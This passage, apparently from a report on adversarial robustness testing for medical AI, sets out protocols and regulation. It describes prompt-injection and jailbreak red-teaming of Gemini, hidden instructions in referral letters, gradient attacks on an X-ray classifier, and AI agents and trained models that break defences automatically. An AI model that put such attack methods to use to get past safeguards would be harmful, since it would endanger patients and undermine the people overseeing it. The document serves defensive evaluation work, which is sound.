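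The new model looked much more robust on a fixed test than under adaptive attacks. Before running the adaptive attacks, Shi and colleagues tried 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. The prompts covered a wider range of tasks than the table, so the 18% isn't directly comparable with TAP's 94.6%. But the researchers say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without the adaptive attacks.

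The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in other ways, including being more capable in general. Shi and colleagues think this may have made it easier to attack in ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow hostile ones better. They report no noticeable loss of general ability, citing a public leaderboard score that matched those of other top models. Comparing Gemini 2.5 with and without the adversarial training would have been more informative.

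Combining defences helped more. With the warning added to both models, TAP succeeded on the calendar task 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 and 10.8% against Gemini 2.0. But the team generated its training examples with TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search, then tested the model on new injections from the same three programs. Shi and colleagues accept that the training may also protect against other methods, but they cannot measure how much.

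## Test designs that guard against overfitting to known attacks

Google DeepMind could have measured how much of the protection carried over to a new attack by also training a version of Gemini on two of its three attack programs and testing it on the third. Developers of medical models can use the same design, and several others that address different sources of false confidence.

### Leaving out one attack family at a time

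An attack family is a group of attacks that search for errors in a similar way. In a leave-one-family-out test, the developers build the defence with every known family except one, attack it with the missing family, and repeat this for each family in turn. They also need a defence built with all the families and a model with no defence, so that they can calculate how much of the benefit survives:

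$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{R_{\text{without}} - R_0}{R_{\text{with}} - R_0}$$

All three scores are measured on attacks from one family. R<sub>with</sub> is the score of the defence built with that family, R<sub>without</sub> is the score of the defence built without it, and R<sub>0</sub> is the score of the undefended model. The robust sensitivities below are invented.

| Family left out | No defence | Built without it | Built with it | Carry-over |
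|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attacks such as PGD | 5% | 41% | 66% | 59% |
| Attacks that look for the smallest harmful change | 6% | 62% | 68% | 90% |
| Search without gradients | 20% | 70% | 74% | 93% |
| Transfer from substitute models | 40% | 76% | 78% | 95% |

A developer who saw only the "built with it" column would expect the classifier to catch at least 66% of pneumonias under any one of these attacks. Judging by the first row, a new attack family as strong as PGD could lower that share to about 41%.

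How attacks are grouped into families strongly affects the result. A test that treated two near-identical attacks, such as BIM and PGD, as separate families would show nearly perfect carry-over between them.

The test requires one extra training run per attack family. It is also hard to carry out strictly, because developers who know about PGD can't forget it when they choose a network or a filter. The test can only leave out families that somebody has already invented.

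### Sealed attacks and sealed patients

Sealing limits what the developers know. Before the first round, a custodian from outside the development team sets aside some patients' data and some attack families, and the developers never see either.

For white-box attacks, the custodian should seal the attack program rather than a set of altered images, because the program can compute new images from the finished model's gradient. The custodian should also record a digital fingerprint of the program and its settings, so that nobody can substitute a weaker attack without detection.

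Testing on sealed patients guards against luck and memorisation, and testing with sealed attacks guards against a defence that fits only the known attacks. But sealing patients leaves the developers with fewer patients to train on, and an attack is no longer sealed once the developers have learned how it works and changed the defence in response.

The developers will want to know why a model failed, so the custodian has to decide how much to tell them. A list of the misclassified X-rays would help them most, but it would turn the sealed X-rays into training data. A pass or fail result reveals far less, and Thresholdout allows an amount in between. The custodian can reveal more about attacks than about patients, because attackers can write a new attack more easily than a hospital can find a thousand new pneumonia patients.

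A sealed attack is a seriously limited test because its designers chose it before the defence existed and couldn't tailor it to how the defence works.

### A final attack on the frozen defence

The developers therefore need to run an adaptive attack after they have frozen the defence, meaning that they no longer change the model's parameters, the filters or any threshold. Athalye and colleagues compare this final attack to evaluating a model on test data. The comparison is useful for deciding when to run the attack, but the attack provides weaker evidence than a test does. A test on new patients gives an unbiased estimate of ordinary accuracy, whereas an adaptive attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and that bound is loose if the attack is weak.

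Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed how much this step can matter. The defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Its developers had tested it with AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues reproduced that test on 100 small colour photographs with a budget of 8/255, then built their own attack in stages:

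| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy with a simpler way of combining predictions, then transferred | 32.6% |
| The same, averaging the gradient over the defence's random choices | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

The transferred attack worked because the defence's rule for combining predictions hid the gradient. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the rule with a plain average, PGD found harmful images, and many of these also fooled the real defence. An attacker would need to study the defence to think of this attack.

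Suppose the developers then replace that rule with another. The old attack images may now fail, either because the model no longer makes the underlying errors or because it now makes them on slightly different images. Rerunning the old attack can't show which is true. The developers also chose the new rule because it stopped the old attack, so that attack is now one of the known attacks. The new rule has to be tested with a new attack, designed by someone who has studied the rule.

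### A separate attack team

Developers have a poor record of testing their own defences, which is a reason not to have them design the final attack, even though nobody knows the defence better. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of their developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen defences and reduced each one's accuracy substantially below what was originally claimed.

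The researchers needed no new techniques. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, guessed why the original test might have failed, wrote a loss that rises as the attack gets closer to success, and revised it after each attempt. Their attacks were simpler than those the developers had used. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

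This is good evidence for using a separate team, but it doesn't show how much independence itself helped, because Tramèr and colleagues were also unusually skilled. A hospital's own testers might do no better than the developers. Developers have a reason to stop looking once their attacks fail, so the attack team's pay and reputation should depend on finding errors.

The attack team needs the trained model and working code. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who attacked the 2018 conference defences spent five times longer rebuilding them than testing them.

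Attackers make mistakes too. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report exaggerated the damage because a bug allowed changes ten times the budget. One of the defence's developers found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and testing them against the original defence with a separate program.

When an attack fails, testers also need to check that it was strong enough to find errors. One method replaces the model's last layer with one that has a known error near every test image, then runs the attack on the altered model. In one case, the attack that developers had used to test their defence found the planted error only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support their claim that the defence worked.

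### Attack effort as a curve

A single robust accuracy figure doesn't show how much effort went into the attack. Suppose the X-ray classifier catches 71% of pneumonias under 20 steps of PGD, 64% under 100 steps and 63% under both 500 and 1,000. A developer who stopped at 20 steps would report 71%. The results at all four step counts show that this figure was still falling at 20 steps and that running PGD for more than 500 steps makes little difference.

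Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of attack steps to check that the attack doesn't improve. They say 100 to 1,000 steps are usually enough for white-box attacks on small photographs with a perturbation limit of 8/255, but attacks that see only the model's outputs can need more than 100,000 queries. They also recommend trying at least ten random starting points.

A second curve should plot robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. If the curve rises, as it did in Ghamizi and colleagues' test of chest X-ray models, or levels off above zero, the attack is faulty. Accuracy must eventually reach zero because an attacker with no limit could swap a pneumonia patient's X-ray for a healthy patient's.

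For the language model, the horizontal axis is the number of attempts per question. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded on 40% of questions after 10 attempts and more than 99% after 100. Real curves usually flatten earlier because some questions are harder to attack than others, but the success rate after one attempt is still a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

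Curves take more computing time and can't reveal errors that the attack would never find. For example, a PGD curve can be flat on a defence that masks its gradient.

### A protocol for the chest X-ray classifier

The protocol below combines these safeguards, with illustrative numbers. It uses the earlier threat model, in which a white-box attacker may change each pixel by up to 4/255 to make the classifier miss pneumonia. Each patient contributes one X-ray.

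| Data | Patients with pneumonia | Patients without | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,000 | 8,000 | Building the defence |
| Tuning | 500 | 500 | Comparing candidates and developing attacks |
| Sealed | 1,200 | 1,200 | At most three looks |

The sealed patients come from hospitals that supplied no training or tuning data. The developers may use the four attack families in the leave-one-out table, but the custodian keeps two more families sealed. The first uses only the classifier's decisions and moves along the border between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The second alters an X-ray until a layer inside the network responds to it as it would to a healthy patient's X-ray.

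1. The developers and the custodian write down the threat model, the acceptance rule and the maximum number of looks.
2. The developers run as many rounds as they like on the training and tuning patients.
3. They run the leave-one-family-out test on their preferred defence. If carry-over is below 50% for any family, they go back to step 2.
4. They freeze the classifier and give the custodian a copy of everything it needs to run.
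5. A separate attack team gets the same copy and four weeks to design an adaptive attack, using only the tuning patients. The team also runs its attack on a deliberately weakened copy to show that it can find known errors.
6. The custodian runs all six families and the adaptive attack on the sealed patients. A separate program checks that every altered pixel is within the budget. A pneumonia counts as caught only if the classifier flags it under every attack.
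7. The custodian tells both teams only whether the classifier passed.
8. If it failed, the attack team gives the developers its adaptive attack, which joins the known attack set. The developers return to step 2, and the next frozen classifier gets a new adaptive attack. After three failures, they need new sealed patients.

To pass, the classifier must catch at least 757 of the 1,200 sealed pneumonias under attack, or 63.1%. The target is 60%, and the extra 3.1 points allow for luck. If a classifier with a true robust sensitivity of 60% had a 5% chance of passing each look, it would pass at least one of three independent looks about 14% of the time. The protocol therefore divides the 5% by three, to about 1.7% per look. A classifier with a true robust sensitivity of 65% against these attacks would still pass a given look about 92% of the time.

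The correction is milder than the one for a tree of updates because testing stops once a classifier passes, so only three classifiers can ever reach the custodian, one for each look. This works only if neither team learns anything else about the sealed patients, which is why the custodian runs the attacks.

The classifier's sensitivity on unaltered X-rays must also stay within 3 points of the original model's, and its false alarms must stay within the limit. The custodian also attacks the healthy X-rays and publishes the results after the last look. If the classifier flags nearly every altered X-ray, healthy or not, it has probably learned to detect the alteration.

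Finding the sealed patients takes the most work. If 5% of X-rays show pneumonia, a hospital has to go through about 24,000 patients to find 1,200 cases. With 300 cases instead, the pass mark would rise to about 66%, and a classifier at 65% would usually fail.

Even if the classifier passes, its true robustness could be below 60%, because the margin for luck covers the choice of patients but not the choice of attacks.

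### Changes for a clinical language model

For the language model, clinical scenarios take the place of patients. Questions written from one template are nearly identical, so the custodian should keep them in the same set, as a hospital does with one patient's images. Clinicians who wrote none of the other scenarios should write the sealed ones.

The attack families are strategies such as rewording, irrelevant clinical details, pressure over several turns and instructions hidden in a referral letter. The custodian could keep attacks in other languages, and one more strategy that the developers haven't used, sealed from them. Since no ε limits how much a question can change, clinicians have to confirm that the answer in the key is still correct for each altered question. Testers also need a control in which they harmlessly reword each question as many times as the attackers alter it.

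Clean performance should include how often the model refuses legitimate questions. Otherwise, a model that refuses everything could pass.

The final test should use a different judge from the one used in the rounds. Clinicians should check answers the judge marked safe as well as those it marked harmful, because checking only the latter would not reveal the harmful answers it missed. Suppose a test makes 20 attempts on each of 600 scenarios and the judge marks 1,000 of the 12,000 answers as harmful. If clinicians read 200 of the answers marked safe and find four harmful ones, the judge has probably missed about 220.

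Freezing the defence is also harder, because the developers may rent the underlying model from another company. If that company updates the model, the defence has changed, and the old adaptive attack no longer counts as final. The final attack is as necessary here as it is for images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safety training) and prompt injections.

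### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

The most expensive step in the protocol is four weeks of expert work on every frozen version. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this work is unavoidable, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. They conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

AutoAttack, published the same year, may look like a counterexample. It runs four attacks without any tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress slows and restart from the best image so far. The third looks for the smallest harmful change, and the fourth searches without gradients. One of the PGD versions builds on this loss:

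$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here z<sub>y</sub> is the score for the correct class, and z<sub>π1</sub> and z<sub>π3</sub> are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, so scaling can't hide the gradient in the way that defeated PGD earlier. But a classifier that chooses between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" has no third score, and the version of the loss that AutoAttack uses also needs a fourth. Testers of a two-class model have to use another loss, such as the plain difference between the two scores, and should report the change.

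Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not the ultimate attack, so they don't really contradict Tramèr and colleagues. The public leaderboard RobustBench also allows for stronger attacks. For more than 120 models, it lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy anyone has found, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The gap of about 50 points that Zhang and colleagues found shows why the lowest known accuracy is needed.

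AI agents challenge a defence more directly, because they can read its paper and code and write an attack for it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents 75 image defences to break. One agent broke 75% of the 24 defences rewritten as clean teaching exercises but only 13% of the 51 from real research code. The best agent on those 51 broke 21%. Adding a published attack on the same defence to the agent's instructions hardly helped. These agents used models that are now well out of date, so the figures show that some automation was possible in early 2025, but not how much is possible today.

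Developers can also train a model to attack. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on one set of harmful goals and tested it on others. Training raised its success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the training goals and from 20.87% to 29.35% on the held-out goals. The two sets used different scoring methods, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but the much larger gain on the training goals suggests that attack models overfit too. For some held-out goals, success peaked early in training and then fell. A team that relied on such a model to find attacks could therefore miss the kinds of harm left out of the model's training.

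Tramèr and colleagues' claim was fair for the tools of 2020 but is too strong as a claim about what is possible. The protocol doesn't need to settle the question, because any attack that finds an error within the threat model counts, whether a person or an agent designed it. The attack team should therefore use agents and add whatever they find. An agent's failure to break a defence should be treated as weak evidence that the defence works until that agent has broken comparable defences that experts know to be weak.

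### AI agents as clinical security auditors

In July 2026, Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, reported the first results of a test designed specifically for medical models. Three AI agents received a trained model, patient data and written instructions, including pseudocode for each step. They had to write and run the code for four checks:

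- how much FGSM lowers the AUC
- whether an attacker can tell which patients were in the training data
- whether the model's stated probabilities match real outcomes
- how far patients' data can move towards the opposite diagnosis before the prediction changes

The agents then combined the results into a score out of 100, with FGSM contributing 35%. Every agent audited each of six models three times, for 54 runs in all. Three of the models were for breast cancer and three for deaths in intensive care. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs with results close enough to the reference values for full marks. GPT-4o did so in 11 of its 18. The experiment cost about $47.

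The experiment shows that agents can carry out a specified audit cheaply, but not that the audit is a good one. For example, the audit tested the "hardened" models, which were sets of decision trees, with FGSM, the same attack used to alter some of their training data. Both hardened models got a perfect FGSM score of 1.000, while the undefended breast cancer model got 0.004.

The test may also have been too weak to reveal anything. Decision trees have no gradient, so the audit computed FGSM's changes from a simple substitute model and applied them to the trees. Eniolade acknowledges that a perfect score could mean either that the hardened models resist attack or that the substitute's gradients were useless for attacking them, and that the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

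The overall score does not reflect this uncertainty. The hardened breast cancer model scored 90.41, above the 80 needed for the verdict "PRODUCTION". If a better attack lowered its FGSM score to 0.5, the total would fall to about 72.9 and the verdict would change to "CONDITIONAL". The agents were graded on how closely their results matched the reference results, so an agent that invented a stronger attack and exposed the problem would have lost marks.

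The audit also covers only simple models of tabular data, and the scoring system comes from another paper by Eniolade that has not been peer reviewed. An agent like this would be useful for rerunning the known attacks after every change in step 2 of the protocol, but it can't replace step 5.

### Certified robustness

Attack tests give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change up to a certain size can alter the model's answer. For a given set of images and allowed changes, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

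Randomised smoothing is one way to get such a certificate. The developers train a classifier on noisy images. To classify a new X-ray, they make many noisy copies, often 1,000 or more, run the classifier on each and take a vote. If the noise at each pixel is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer would get at least a share p of the votes over all possible noise, with p above one half, no change smaller than this radius can alter the winner:

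$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The guarantee holds because a small change to the X-ray shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the shifted cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much, whichever small change the attacker picks.

The radius limits the total change across the image, ‖δ‖<sub>2</sub>, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ε used in the protocol is a different measure. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 99%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. This covers a change of 148 grey levels to one pixel, or of one level to about 22,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

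The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who changes every pixel by 4/255, because the total change would be 224 × 4/255, or about 3.5. It covers a change to every pixel of only about 0.66/255, less than one grey level. To cover 4/255 with the same p, the noise would need a standard deviation of 1.5, which is larger than the whole range from black to white, and no classifier could read an X-ray with that much noise.

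The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, only that it won't change within the radius. Even that guarantee usually has a small chance of error, because the developers estimate p from a finite number of copies. Carlini and colleagues also point out that such proofs cover specific images and not the next patient's. Developers can use the certified accuracy of a sample to estimate how often future patients will get a certificate, but each new X-ray needs its own vote. A rotated X-ray or one redrawn by an image generator usually lies far outside the radius.

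Certificates are still worth reporting because later attacks can't overturn them if the proof and the code are correct. For the imaginary classifier, the certified figure at 4/255 would probably be close to zero, so it couldn't replace the attack test.

### Digital signatures on images

A hospital can also stop most altered images from reaching the classifier by using digital signatures, as Levy and colleagues recommended. The scanner computes a short fingerprint of the image and signs it with a secret key. Before the classifier runs, other software recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has changed even one pixel by one grey level, the check fails, and the hospital can send the original to a radiologist or repeat the scan.

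This protection doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the pixels. The check rejects images altered by FGSM, by attacks not yet invented or by random damage, all for the same reason. The developers don't tune it against known attacks, so it can't overfit to them.

The scheme depends on a secret key, which is acceptable by the standards Carlini and colleagues set out. The hospital can easily replace the key, and an attacker can't work it out by submitting images.

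The attacker can still steal the key, tamper with the scanner before it signs, or send a genuine signed image of another patient. To guard against the last of these, the signature should cover the patient's identity and the date as well as the pixels. Compression and resizing break a signature, so any software that legitimately changes the image has to check the old signature and add its own. Signatures don't prevent errors caused by a new X-ray machine or a badly positioned patient. They also can't protect a language model from a hostile question, because they verify who sent a message, not whether it is harmless.

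### What a robustness report should disclose

Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could satisfy every item on their own checklist, so a complete report isn't proof of robustness. It does let readers see where the estimate could be wrong. A report on a medical model should give:

- **The threat model:** what the attacker wants, knows and may change, including how the developers measured ε.
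- **Clean performance:** sensitivity, false alarms and any refusals or rejected images, for both the original and the defended model.
- **The patients or scenarios:** how many there were, where they came from, and which ones the developers used for training, tuning and the final test.
- **Every attack:** its settings, whether the developers used it while building the defence, and any substitutions in a standard tool.
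- **The combined result:** the share of cases that withstood every attack, alongside the results for each attack.
- **Attack effort:** curves for the number of steps or attempts and, for images, for the perturbation budget.
- **Carry-over:** the leave-one-family-out results and how the developers defined the families.
- **The final attack:** who designed it, how long they had, what access they had and how they checked that it worked.
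- **The history:** how many candidates the developers tried, how many times anyone looked at the sealed results, what happened each time and what has changed since the freeze.
- **The judge, for free text:** how often it agreed with clinicians on answers it marked harmful and on answers it marked safe.
- **Any certificate:** the type of change it covers, the radius, the chance of error and the share of cases certified.
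- **Access for others:** the code and trained model, or a way for independent testers to use them if the manufacturer won't publish them.

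## Rules for retesting medical AI after a change

The protocol for the X-ray classifier lets the developers repair the defence after a failed test. If hospitals already use the classifier as an approved medical device, each repair changes a regulated product. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Adversarial training can lower sensitivity by several percentage points, so it would usually count as such a change.

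Since December 2022, US law has given manufacturers the option of submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

### What a change control plan contains

The FDA's current recommendations are in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A plan has the same three parts as in the December 2024 edition, which describes them in detail. The right-hand column gives invented entries for the X-ray classifier.

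| Part | What the FDA asks for | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes and the performance they should achieve | Retrain the same network on new X-rays and on copies altered by up to 4/255 |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, test and release the update, with acceptance criteria set in advance | Release only if clean sensitivity is within 3 points of the original model's and robust sensitivity is at least 60% |
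| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks | Fewer misses under attack, but possibly more in routine use |

The test data should be independent of the training and tuning data and should generally come from several sites that supplied neither. They should typically represent the device's intended patients, including their age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease. These conditions protect against overfitting to particular patients or hospitals, but not against overfitting to known attacks. A manufacturer that reuses one test set for every update also needs to apply the corrections for repeated testing described earlier.

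### Whether a security retraining fits

A plan could cover the retraining in the table because the manufacturer can describe it in advance. The FDA would still have to accept the trade-off between ordinary sensitivity and robustness when it reviewed the plan.

A repair against an unexpected attack is harder to fit into the plan. Suppose someone defeats the classifier by rotating X-rays, and the developers want to add a detector for rotated images. The plan covers only retraining against pixel changes, so the detector would probably need a new application if it significantly affected the device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the current edition of the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application. The developers could try to write a broader plan, but the FDA asks for plans that describe specific changes. Repairs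 against new attacks may therefore take longer to reach hospitals than repairs against known ones.

If a retrained model fails an acceptance criterion, the manufacturer can drop the update without breaking the plan. Releasing the update anyway would generally make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA could seize the device or go to court.

The FDA also recommends that public summaries of a device describe the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance an update must reach. A hospital could use such a summary to check whether the manufacturer plans to test its updated models against attacks.

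### What the FDA recommends on security testing

The FDA issued its final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, on 3 February 2026, replacing a June 2025 edition. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, some of the revisions bring it into line with new rules on manufacturers' quality systems. The guidance makes non-binding recommendations on topics including threat modelling and security testing.

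According to MedDeviceGuide, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires manufacturers to list a device's software components and to have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure.

In ordinary security testing, testers look mainly for ways into a device or its network, such as a weak password or an outdated component. A tester who finds none may still not know whether the device's classifier misses pneumonia when someone changes each pixel by 4/255.

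The threats listed in the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices include inputs designed to make a model misclassify. The tests it suggests include penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, and fuzz testing, which feeds software malformed inputs, but neither replaces testing with attacks that use the model's gradient.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against manipulated training data, manipulated pretrained components, inputs designed to make the model fail, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. AI medical devices count as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale.

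The Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's plan. A substantial change to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment, but if the system keeps learning after release, changes the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission's original proposal set the later date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, so the manufacturer of the X-ray classifier would probably have to comply from August 2028.

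None of these American or European rules requires testing with a held-out or adaptive attack. The FDA's guidance is not binding, and section 524B and Article 15 require security without specifying how to attack a model. A manufacturer could train its classifier against PGD, test it with PGD on patients from new hospitals, and plausibly argue that it had complied.

### How acceptable updates add up to a worse model

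Rules for updates also have to limit gradual decline. Some drug trials require only that a new drug be "not much worse" than an existing one. If each drug is compared with the one before it, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first. Statisticians call this bio-creep.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in medical AI. They call an update f′ to a model f acceptable if

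$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - d \;\text{ for every } k, \quad\text{and}\quad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \;\text{ for at least one } k$$

Here m<sub>k</sub> is a performance measure, such as sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients the model correctly clears), and d is the margin. No measure may fall by more than d, and at least one must improve.

Suppose the margin is 5 points. The first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25. The second raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update is acceptable compared with the model before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. After eight updates that alternate in this way, both measures are 5 points below the original model's.

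Feng and colleagues simulated six policies for approving model updates. "Blind" approves every update and "Fixed" approves none, so they serve as reference points for the others. "Reset" compares each update with the last approved model, and "Baseline" compares it with the original.

The other two policies, BAC and BABR, require an update to be acceptable compared with every model approved so far, and they limit errors from repeated testing. BAC allows an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps. BABR is similar but increases its error allowance whenever a model proves clearly better than the previous benchmark.

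The researchers ran each simulation 50 times. In the first simulation, the developer proposed models like those in the example above. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternately got worse and better. In the third, the developer retrained a model on a growing dataset.

| Policy | Worsening proposals, final sensitivity | Rising and falling proposals, final sensitivity | Growing dataset, average sensitivity over time |
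|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

In the first simulation, Reset approved almost nine updates on average, and sensitivity ended 7.3 points below the original model's. Specificity fell by almost as much.

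Baseline avoided this decline but did poorly in the second simulation. Once the model had improved, Baseline allowed it to lose much of the gain, because an update worse than the current model could still beat the original. The acceptance rule in the earlier three-round example has the same weakness, since it compares clean performance only with M<sub>0</sub>.

BAC and BABR did well in both of these simulations. In the third, their caution mainly caused delay. They approved good updates more slowly than Blind did, but every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95% or 96%.

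The guarantees behind BAC and BABR assume that patients and data stay much the same. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of the models change over time, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original model. This final gap of 14 points was unusually large, since the average over the whole period was 2.5 points.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposed a policy for approving updates when conditions change. The policy learns from monitoring data how readily to approve updates, and the model can decline to predict in exchange for a fixed penalty. This limits the average loss as long as conditions change gradually. Attacks may not meet that condition, because Levy and colleagues showed that a single new attack can suddenly defeat a defence.

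### A chain of defences

Defence updates are especially prone to bio-creep because they often reduce ordinary performance to gain robustness. Suppose the X-ray classifier starts with a clean sensitivity of 92%, and the developers make five defence updates, each lowering clean sensitivity by 2 points and raising robust sensitivity. All five would pass a rule that allows a loss of 3 points from the previous version, and clean sensitivity would end at 82%. In a hospital that sees 1,000 pneumonia patients a year, the classifier would miss 180 of them instead of 80.

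Each update is acceptable because robust sensitivity improves, and only one measure has to improve. But if the improvement comes from overfitting to known attacks, the hospital has accepted 100 extra missed pneumonias a year for no real protection.

Comparing each update with every earlier version would stop the decline at the second update, whose clean sensitivity of 88% is 4 points below the original's. However, this stricter rule can also reject an update because an earlier version's score was inflated. Suppose gradient masking gives one approved version an apparent robust sensitivity of 80%. The rule would then reject a later version with a true robust sensitivity of 60% because it seems 20 points worse. Developers therefore need to run each new attack on the earlier versions too, and correct those versions' scores before making the comparison.

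US law partly guards against bio-creep across devices. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change control plan, the FDA must compare the new device with the version it cleared or approved before any changes under that plan. The changed version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later application. These rules don't prevent decline within a single plan, which depends on whether the plan's acceptance criteria compare updates with the original, the previous version or both.

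### Who should choose the tests

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) argues that current rules and validation practices don't adequately protect medical AI from data poisoning, in which an attacker adds manipulated examples to the training data. A poisoned model can work normally until its input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary validation may not reveal the problem.

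The argument draws on 41 security studies, in which 100 to 500 poisoned examples were often enough to compromise a model, typically with success rates of at least 60%. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. If that holds for medical models, 250 poisoned images could be enough in a dataset of a million (0.025%).

Under a change control plan, each retraining on new hospital data gives an attacker another chance to add poisoned examples. Abtahi wants regulators to require adversarial testing, including tests for poisoning, before a device goes on sale and during its continuing validation.

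The evidence that the weakness exists is stronger than the evidence for how often anyone would exploit it in a hospital. The studies were laboratory experiments, many on non-medical data. Abtahi's eight medical attack scenarios are hypothetical, and the estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice an attack is expert judgement. Abtahi's paper describes change control plans as a requirement, although they are optional. Its claim that the AI Act has no specific requirement for adversarial testing is fair, but Article 15 explicitly requires measures against poisoning where appropriate.

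There are also reasonable arguments for letting manufacturers choose the tests. Devices differ in who can access them and what an attacker could gain, so a test for a chatbot open to patients may be useless for a scanner. The FDA already lets manufacturers use approaches not in its guidance, provided those approaches meet the legal requirements. Petrick and colleagues describe similar flexibility in matching test patients to the target population, under the FDA's principle of choosing the least burdensome way to answer a regulatory question. An official list of attacks would also go out of date quickly, and every manufacturer would add it to its set of known attacks.

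Manufacturers benefit from choosing tests their devices will pass. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences built by academic developers, who had less money at stake, and found that even these had all been tested too weakly.

Regulators could require a procedure instead of particular attacks. For example, they could require a separate team to carry out a final attack on each frozen version, as in the protocol for the X-ray classifier, and publish what it tried. Each team could choose attacks that suited the device. The main drawback is delay. If the team needed four weeks, hospitals would have to wait at least that long for an urgent repair or use it before anyone had attacked it properly.
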